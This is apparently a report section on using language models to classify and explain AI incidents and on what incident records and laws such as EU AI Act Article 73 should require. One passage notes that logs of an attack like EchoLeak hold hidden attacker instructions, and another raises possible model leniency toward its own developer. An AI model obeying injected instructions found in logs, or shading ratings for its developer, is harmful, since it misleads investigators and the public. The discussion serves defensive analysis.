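Category choices are easier to score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning*, had GPT-4o infer pilots' unsafe acts and their preconditions from witness narratives. A prompt that led the model through HFACS step by step worked better than generic prompts, and the model surpassed human experts on certain types of error. Scores in such tests depend heavily on the prompt, so each one applies to a model and prompt together. iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* compares six prompting techniques on 215 fatal accidents. The best technique let the model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack.

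In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) tested several small or low-cost models on about 100 accident narratives from the NTSB's database and trained one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, for the task.

| Model | Every code correct | At least one code correct | Share of assigned codes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 46% |
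| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 4% | 74% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 18% | 88% | 52% |

The first measure is harsh, because one extra code makes the whole answer wrong. The second is too generous, because a model that lists many codes for every accident will usually get at least one right. GPT-5-mini's published scores imply that it found about 84 percent of the codes in the answer key but assigned 2.3 times as many codes as the key contained. Anyone who used it to count causes would get totals that were far too high.

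The Llama model also produced codes that don't exist in HFACS. Early in training, its penalties were equivalent to five or six invented codes per answer, and later settled at around one. A simple program can delete such codes, but it can't detect a real code that is wrong for the accident.

Ahmadi and colleagues didn't test people on the same narratives. That matters because Ergai's trained coders disagreed too often about skill-based and decision errors, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be reasonable alternatives to the answer key. Private flights rarely involve organisational factors, so the test covered only unsafe acts and preconditions. It doesn't measure how well these models identify failures of supervision or company management.

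### How the MIT tracker classifies incidents

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tool called Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned risk categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each type of harm using only the structured list from the first call, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision and assessed whether the reports contained enough information.

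Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20 percent of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents and that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

In a pilot MIT published in June 2026, two experts independently classified ten incidents under five schemes, then agreed on a consensus answer for each. The researchers compared eight models' answers with that consensus. The experts' independent classifications had agreed only modestly. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close answers, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act.

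Several models matched or beat the experts' agreement on three of the schemes straight away. But on the EU risk level, four of the eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level of agreement on every scheme.

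This evidence is encouraging but weak. On some of the schemes, a single incident changes the score by ten percentage points. The researchers also improved the prompt using the same ten incidents they scored it on, so the score on new incidents could be lower. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because a consensus has fewer mistakes than one expert's answers and is therefore easier to agree with.

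*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has a larger sample but the same problem with its prompt. Its researchers used a language model to identify which work tasks each incident involved. After the researchers refined the prompt, the model's agreement with two people's consensus rose from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.97, but both figures come from the same 100 incidents.

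The pilot also didn't test whether models can explain incidents. One of the five schemes is called causal, and every model did well on it, but it records only broad attributes, such as whether the harm was intentional and whether it arose before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also lists possible causes that the model identified for individual incidents. None of the five schemes covers these causes, so readers should treat them as hypotheses.

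### Finding one kind of harm

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku for a narrower task: searching incident records for a specified harm, such as injuries from self-driving vehicles. Three or four people checked a sample. The table gives average kappas between pairs of people and between the model and a person.

| Decision | Self-driving injuries: people | Self-driving injuries: model | Chatbots: people | Chatbots: model |
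|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record concern the right subject? | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Did the specified harm happen? | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Does the record match on both? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on the final decision at least as well as they agreed with each other. But for self-driving vehicles it was much worse at deciding whether the harm had happened, and the combined score doesn't show this. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check. They ran one model once, and one of the human raters for the chatbot question matched it perfectly, which suggests that the rater may have seen the model's answers.

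Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies. Current models would probably score higher, but no model can determine from a short news story what a company's managers knew.

### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in 94 percent of repeated runs on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 69 percent. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly beat the experts' agreement on severity.

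Repeating a prompt mainly measures the randomness in a model's output. If the prompt defines a category badly or the record omits a fact, the model can make the same mistake every time. For example, a model that treats "post-deployment" as meaning "on a public road" would label the Tempe test car "post-deployment" in every run. Users can turn down the randomness, which makes the answers more alike without making them more accurate.

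Using several models is a better check. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models, including DeepSeek V3, to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of weakness in language models or mark them as out of scope. It treated incidents on which the models disagreed as ambiguous. This is an easy way to find the cases that most need a human reader. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people who worked separately.

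### Causes that aren't in the record

Language models can fill gaps in a record with plausible details. De Morais and colleagues tested a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on an anonymised aviation incident that they had kept out of its additional training. It matched the majority answer of 72 people on 78 percent of the multiple-choice questions. But its longer answers sometimes mentioned systems the aircraft didn't have, or confused the captain with the first officer. It also wrote that the crew had completed every checklist when the narrative implied they had completed only some.

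Invented causes can be harder to spot than invented equipment. In its AcciMap text for flight 5390, ChatGPT listed "economic policies" among the causes. Fowler and colleagues say that the official report concentrated on levels below central government. Other researchers have made an argument similar to ChatGPT's about deregulation, and the claim may be true, but a reader of the AcciMap would not know that the official report didn't support it.

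The opposite problem is that a model may reproduce the investigators' conclusions from its training data and appear to have worked them out. Flight 5390 is well documented online, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge, and the official findings on Tempe are public. Researchers can check whether a model is repeating published findings by giving it only the AI Incident Database's one-sentence description of Tempe. If its output mentions that the software paused for a second before braking, that detail must have come from its training data. They could also change a detail in the file, such as the number of operators in the car, and see whether the output contains the changed version or the real one.

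A fairer test would use unpublished incidents or ones that happened after the model's training data ended. In a real analysis, facts from the model's training data can still be useful leads if somebody finds the source.

### Requiring a quotation for every factor

Analysts can catch many invented causes by making the model quote the passage that supports each factor. Take this invented news report:

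> A pharmacy's chatbot told a customer to take double the maximum dose of a painkiller. The pharmacy launched the chatbot in March. Staff check a sample of its answers every week.

A model might propose the five factors below.

| Proposed factor | Quoted passage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommended an unsafe dose | "told a customer to take double the maximum dose" | Keep |
| Staff did not check every answer | "Staff check a sample of its answers" | Keep, but with no arrow to the harm yet |
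| The pharmacy rushed the launch | "launched the chatbot in March" | Reject, because the passage doesn't mention haste |
| The regulator had not reviewed the chatbot | "The regulator never examined it" | Reject, because the passage isn't in the report |
| No pharmacist tested the chatbot | None | Turn into a question for the pharmacy |

A program can search for each quotation and reject the fourth factor, whose quotation isn't in the records. A person still has to read the third factor's quotation, which is real but irrelevant. An arrow from one factor to another needs its own evidence, because a passage that supports two factors separately doesn't show that one caused the other. The second factor would get an arrow only if the pharmacy's records showed that staff would probably have caught this answer if they had checked every answer.

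The quotations must come from the original reports, not from the model's summary. The justifications in the MIT tracker are useful for finding mistakes, but a model can write a convincing justification for a cause that no report mentions.

This rule doesn't help with factors the model misses. It also favours causes near the front line, since news reports cover those in more detail. Analysts should therefore keep unsupported suggestions in a separate list of questions instead of deleting them.

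### Second coder or sole analyst

The best argument for letting models work alone, as for provisional AcciMaps, is that the realistic alternative is often no analysis. Human coders disagree a lot too. A model can also reclassify the whole collection when editors change a scheme, which Mylius gives as a reason for automating the work. This would give old incidents the new labels they lack.

That argument is fairly convincing for sorting incidents by harm or sector, but much weaker for identifying causes, where tests on AI incidents have barely started and a wrong answer could lead a company to fix the wrong thing.

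A lone analyst can use a model as a second coder and compare its answers with their own. The analyst should finish coding before seeing the model's answers, because people may be inclined to accept them. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, two researchers marked whether they agreed with the model's answers, so their high agreement with each other (a kappa of 0.89) may partly reflect that they both started from those answers.

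For large collections, a sensible compromise is to have a model code everything and people code a random sample without seeing its answers. Suppose a model finds supervision failures in 300 of 1,600 incidents. People check 100 of those and confirm 60. They also check 100 of the other 1,300 and find 5 that the model missed. The corrected estimate is 300 × 0.60 + 1,300 × 0.05 = 245. The second term is quite uncertain, since 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent, or roughly 26 to 143 missed incidents. But editors can estimate the uncertainty in the total from the sample, which they couldn't do from the model's count alone.

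For a serious incident, a person should do the analysis and use a language model to search long logs, suggest factors and look for missing feedback.

### When a developer's model analyses its developer's incident

The MIT tracker has used Anthropic's Claude models to classify incidents from across the industry, so an Anthropic model may rate the severity of harm from Anthropic's own products. None of these studies measured whether models are lenient towards their developers, and the models may not be. But a developer controls how its model is trained, so readers would have good reason to doubt a favourable rating.

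A model may also share the weakness that caused the incident. The records of an attack like EchoLeak contain the attacker's hidden instructions, and a model that failed to separate them from the user's requests could fail again while analysing the logs. Analysts should run the model without access to email or other tools, so that it can't act on those instructions.

Using a competitor's model doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest, because that model could be biased in the other direction. Editors could use models from two or more other developers and have a person settle any differences. If confidential logs can't leave the company, an outside investigator could run a different model there.

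Editors can also test whether a model favours its own developer by giving it the same record several times, changing only the developer's name, and comparing the severity ratings and causes it assigns. If the model rates the harm as milder whenever the record names its own developer, editors should use a different model for that developer's incidents.

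## What AI incident records would need to contain

Neither a person nor a language model can establish a cause if the record contains no evidence of it. Better analysis of AI incidents therefore depends largely on what developers and the organisations using their systems write down, keep and hand over.

### Contents that follow from the methods

The table lists what analysts would need and who needs each item most.

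| Item | What to record | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When the event began, when someone noticed, when staff stopped the system and when the harm ended | Users of all four methods |
| Versions | The exact model, software and settings | CAST users, and anyone rerunning the incident |
| Prompts, tool actions and outputs | What the system received, what it did and what came back | CAST and FRAM users |
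| Human control | Who could have intervened, what they saw and how long they had | CAST users |
| Decisions and approvals | Who approved the release, permissions and safeguards, and on what evidence | AcciMap and CAST users, and HFACS coders for the two upper levels |
| Earlier changes | Changes to software, staffing, rules or workload in the preceding months | AcciMap and FRAM users |
| Normal operation | A sample of similar tasks that went well | FRAM users, and HFACS coders for routine violations |
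| Regulators' actions | What they required, checked and knew | AcciMap and CAST users |
| Amount of use | The number of tasks, conversations or miles in the same period | Anyone calculating rates |

Every entry should also say whether it is known, estimated or unknown, so that a later analyst doesn't mistake a guess for a finding.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form asks for an incident's end date without defining it. Their own template defines it as the date when the system returned to normal. But someone wrongly refused a benefit may go without money for months after the developer has fixed the software, so a record should also give the date when the harm to people ended.

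An incident record for an AI agent needs to contain more than a transcript. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Developers should also record whether the agent got access with the user's password, with the developer's, or through an account it created. To rerun the incident, investigators also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

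The measure of use in an incident rate has to cover only the use that could lead to the harm. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, for example, dividing by all conversations instead of those about self-harm would have made the rate fall whenever conversations about unrelated topics, such as recipes, increased.

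Companies need to collect much of this before anything goes wrong, because staff forget why they made decisions. Sidhu and colleagues propose a time-stamped record of model updates, changes to tool access and deployment approvals, stored so that tampering is detectable. They also reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers, and about half indicated a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. The others may have one they don't describe publicly.

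### Do existing proposals cover organisational causes?

Researchers and policy bodies have proposed several lists of what AI incident records should contain. The OECD published 29 criteria in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). In the same year, Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out the key components of a mandatory reporting scheme. The table compares these two proposals, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, with Ezell and colleagues' list of evidence and Sidhu and colleagues' own template.

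| Proposal | Details of the system and its use | Causes | Organisational causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Setting, autonomy and interactions with other systems | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | The causal categories described concern users and technology |
| CSET | Technical data, including documents that describe the model and its training data | Evidence about the surrounding context | Covered as part of the context |
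| Ezell and colleagues | Logs, system documents, change histories and details of tools | Evidence for each technical, contextual or cognitive cause | No records of staffing, deadlines or who approved a release |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Version, intended use, actual use and known safeguards | A description, plus boxes for suspected factors | Boxes for "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps" |

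All four proposals cover what the system was and how people were using it. Ezell and colleagues' evidence list is the most useful for explaining what an agent did, while Sidhu and colleagues' template covers management most explicitly. Together they would give an analyst most of what is needed for a partial CAST analysis.

An analyst learns very little from a ticked box for "organisational context". After the Tempe crash, Uber could have ticked it whether the problem was the smaller crew, the unwatched video or the lack of a safety plan. A record would be more useful if it included who approved the release, which tests they had seen, what objections staff had raised, and what had changed in staffing or deadlines.

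Neither the evidence list nor the template includes a specific request for uneventful runs or the total amount of use. A developer that kept complete logs, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, could supply both, but only for as long as it stored the logs.

### What the law requires

Legal duties matter more than voluntary proposals for evidence that could embarrass a company. The table compares three that already exist on paper.

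| Duty | First report due | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | The likely cause, then possible root causes in the final report |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The chain of events, then a root cause analysis |
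| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short, plain description of the incident |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act (*Sharing of information on serious incidents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities and investigate them. The first report may be incomplete. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and credit decisions and some built into regulated products.

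Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026 but probably won't have much practical effect until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell a hiring system today and never have to report an incident under Article 73, provided it doesn't significantly change the design.

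The draft form for these reports, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a free-text field for root causes but none specifically for organisational ones. The question most closely related to management is whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate. A provider could complete the form by describing a software fault and answering "yes" to both parts of that question, without mentioning any decision by a manager.

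A greater problem is that some incidents may never be reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would exclude incidents caused by users' unexpected misuse or errors. This exclusion makes sense for deliberate tampering, but it could also let a provider avoid reporting by blaming the user before anyone has investigated why the user made the error. AI built into motor vehicles is also exempt because vehicles have their own rules. A crash like the one at Tempe would therefore meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the provider would not have to report it under the Act.

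The EU has a separate duty for the general-purpose models it considers riskiest, which has applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, developers who follow the code send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The root cause analysis covers the model's harmful outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is much better technical evidence than a news report provides, but a developer could supply all of it without explaining why managers released the model.

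California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require them to explain the cause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that legislators adopted California's definition in place of the original, which depended on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Large developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Large developers there will also need annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors might find weak approval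 procedures before an incident, whereas incident reports are written afterwards.

The public will see little of this evidence. Mengesha and colleagues found that New York, the EU and California do not require publication of the reports. However, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some of these systems, must publish the main content of its decisions when it finds that a company has broken the rules. Outsiders may therefore learn what caused an incident that led to a penalty, but not what caused one that a company reported and handled well.

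### Near misses or only actual harm?

Dixon and Frase want companies to report all incidents and near misses, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues cite one argument for this, that harms can look insignificant one at a time but be severe in total. By contrast, the Commission argues in its draft guidance that limiting reports to serious incidents prevents a flow of information that requires no action from the authorities.

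The Commission has a point, because an authority with thousands of unread reports won't learn much from them. But the limit also delays learning until somebody gets hurt, even though a near miss can have nearly all the same causes. The EU's code for general-purpose models partly addresses this by requiring developers who report a serious incident to include any related patterns they have detected, such as data on near misses. This information helps explain the incident but comes too late to prevent it.

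A better compromise would be for developers to report regular totals of near misses, with full details only when luck prevented serious harm. If a safeguard stops an agent from sending money to a fraudster, the system has worked, and counting the incident in the total is probably enough. If the payment fails only because the account happens to be empty, investigators should find out why no safeguard stopped it.

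### Fixed fields or free text?

The Commission relies on free text to describe causes, whereas the OECD offers categories. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. Categories also make reports easier to count. But a company that has just discovered an incident rarely knows its causes, and it can easily tick a "human error" box instead of looking further. Even trained coders working from good evidence often disagree about which HFACS categories apply.

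It would be better to use fixed fields for facts, such as versions and dates, and specific questions with free-text answers for causes. Trained coders could add categories after the evidence had been collected. The template from Sidhu and colleagues partly works this way, since reporters first describe what the system did without explaining it, then give suspected factors separately. Sidhu and colleagues also want reports in a machine-readable format so that other researchers can apply finer categories later.

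### Logs, privacy and trade secrets

An investigator would like a developer to keep everything, but many users would prefer it to delete their conversations quickly. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer some customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. If an agent entered the wrong figure on a tax form in February and the user found out in May, a log kept for only 30 days would be gone before anyone knew there was an incident. The EU's code requires developers to keep their documentation for at least five years, but this doesn't help investigators if the developer has already deleted the log.

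Removing names from logs does not fully protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They would also allow longer storage for riskier work, such as when agents help with financial decisions or make purchases. The longer storage seems reasonable, since the privacy risk is easier to justify when a mistake could cost somebody their savings. Version histories, approvals and usage totals contain little personal information, so companies could keep those for years.

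A first report doesn't need to include private conversations. OpenAI uses conversation IDs to find the relevant logs when users report problems, and a company could put such an ID in its report while keeping the log secure. The AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents needed to assess compliance for systems under the Office's supervision.

Repairing a system can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance lists software updates, changes to log files and overwritten training data among the possible alterations. The provider does not need permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long. A developer should still save a copy of the old version, because investigators may need to rerun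 it.

Trade secrets raise a similar conflict. A developer may have good reason to stop competitors from seeing its code or attackers from learning how its safeguards work. But Ezell and colleagues point out that if incident data stays inside the company, outsiders can't check the company's analysis or hold it accountable. They suggest letting investigators examine the model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. Investigators could then publish the causes without the code. For example, reporting that nobody tested an update on repeating appointments would help other companies and is unlikely to reveal a valuable secret.

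### Protection for those who report

People are more likely to report an incident honestly if doing so won't seriously harm them. The Commission's draft form therefore states that submitting it does not establish that the AI system failed or caused harm. act legal says the Commission takes the same approach for general-purpose models, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

There is good reason to doubt that these reports will be detailed, because the authorities that receive them also enforce the law. The AI Office can inspect a company, question its staff and impose fines, including for incomplete replies to its requests for information. These powers could produce the evidence about decisions that CAST analysts usually lack, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its first report as short as possible.

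Victims and the public have a strong case against giving full immunity to companies that report incidents. The Commission lists accountability among the aims of reporting, and a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for a dangerous product by reporting it. Full immunity would also reward companies that report hazards instead of fixing them.

Protection should cover the act of reporting and what staff tell safety investigators, as long as they report promptly and honestly. It shouldn't cover the underlying facts, so a court could still obtain the original logs and approvals, and the authorities could still punish a company that hid or falsified them. Separating the investigators from the officials who impose fines, as the United States does with the NTSB, would make the protection easier to trust.

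### One invented incident at two depths

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments. On 5 March, a manager asks it to cancel a doctor's Friday clinic because the doctor is ill. She means the next day's clinic, but the agent cancels all 12 remaining Friday clinics. Each clinic has 18 patients, so the agent cancels 216 appointments, 198 of them by mistake. One patient misses an important treatment on 13 March and is in hospital by 21 March. Staff discover the error on 23 March.

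The table shows what the hospital might report at first and what a full investigation might add.

| Item | First notice, 25 March | Full investigation file |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Cancellation on 5 March (known), discovery on 23 March (known), end of harm (unknown) | The agent acted at 16:42 on 5 March. Staff restored the clinics on 24 March, and the patient went home on 2 April |
| Versions | Scheduling agent 4.2 (known), underlying model (unknown) | Exact model and settings, with a saved copy of version 4.1 |
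| Prompts, tool actions and outputs | "Cancel the Friday clinic" (the manager's recollection), with a log ID | The log confirms the wording and shows one command that cancelled the whole series |
| Human control | The manager could have reversed it (known), what she saw (unknown) | She saw "Clinic cancelled", without dates or a total |
| Decisions and approvals | Unknown | The developer's release manager approved version 4.2 after tests on single clinics only. A tester had asked for more time |
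| Earlier changes | Software update on 2 March (known), its relevance (unknown) | The update let one command cancel a series. A safety check required approval for more than 20 cancellations but counted commands, not appointments |
| Normal operation | Not yet collected | In the 12 weeks before the update, 12 requests gave no date, and the agent handled all of them correctly |
| Regulators' actions | Unknown | The health regulator reviewed the original system but did not require a review of updates |
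| Amount of use | Unknown | Five hospitals made 30 such requests after the update. Three gave no date, and all three led to the same error |
| Suspected cause | Unclear instruction (estimated) | The update and the faulty safety check, together with a request that gave no date |

The full file shows that requests without a date had caused no trouble before the update. An analyst who had only the first notice would not know this, and might reasonably advise managers to include a date in every request, which would help only when they remembered. A check that counted appointments would have made the agent stop and wait for approval, however the manager had worded her request.

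The choice of denominator matters because, after the update, the agent made the error in three of 30 requests, or 10 percent, but in all three requests that gave no date. In the other two cases, staff noticed within an hour and restored the clinics. Those near misses happened at different hospitals, so neither hospital knew about the other's. If the developer had received both reports before 5 March, it might have withdrawn the update in time.

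The investigators could test the technical explanation by giving both versions the same request many times. If version 4.1 cancelled one clinic and version 4.2 cancelled the series, the update would be a well-supported cause. A CAST analyst could use the file to explain why the approval check failed and what information the manager lacked. An AcciMap analyst could add an arrow from the limited testing to the release of the faulty update.

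The reason for the limited testing might still be uncertain. Suppose the release manager has left the company and declines an interview, and the only evidence is the tester's memory that everyone was worried about a deadline. The file should then record deadline pressure as "estimated", and the analyst should mark the arrow from it to the short tests as provisional.
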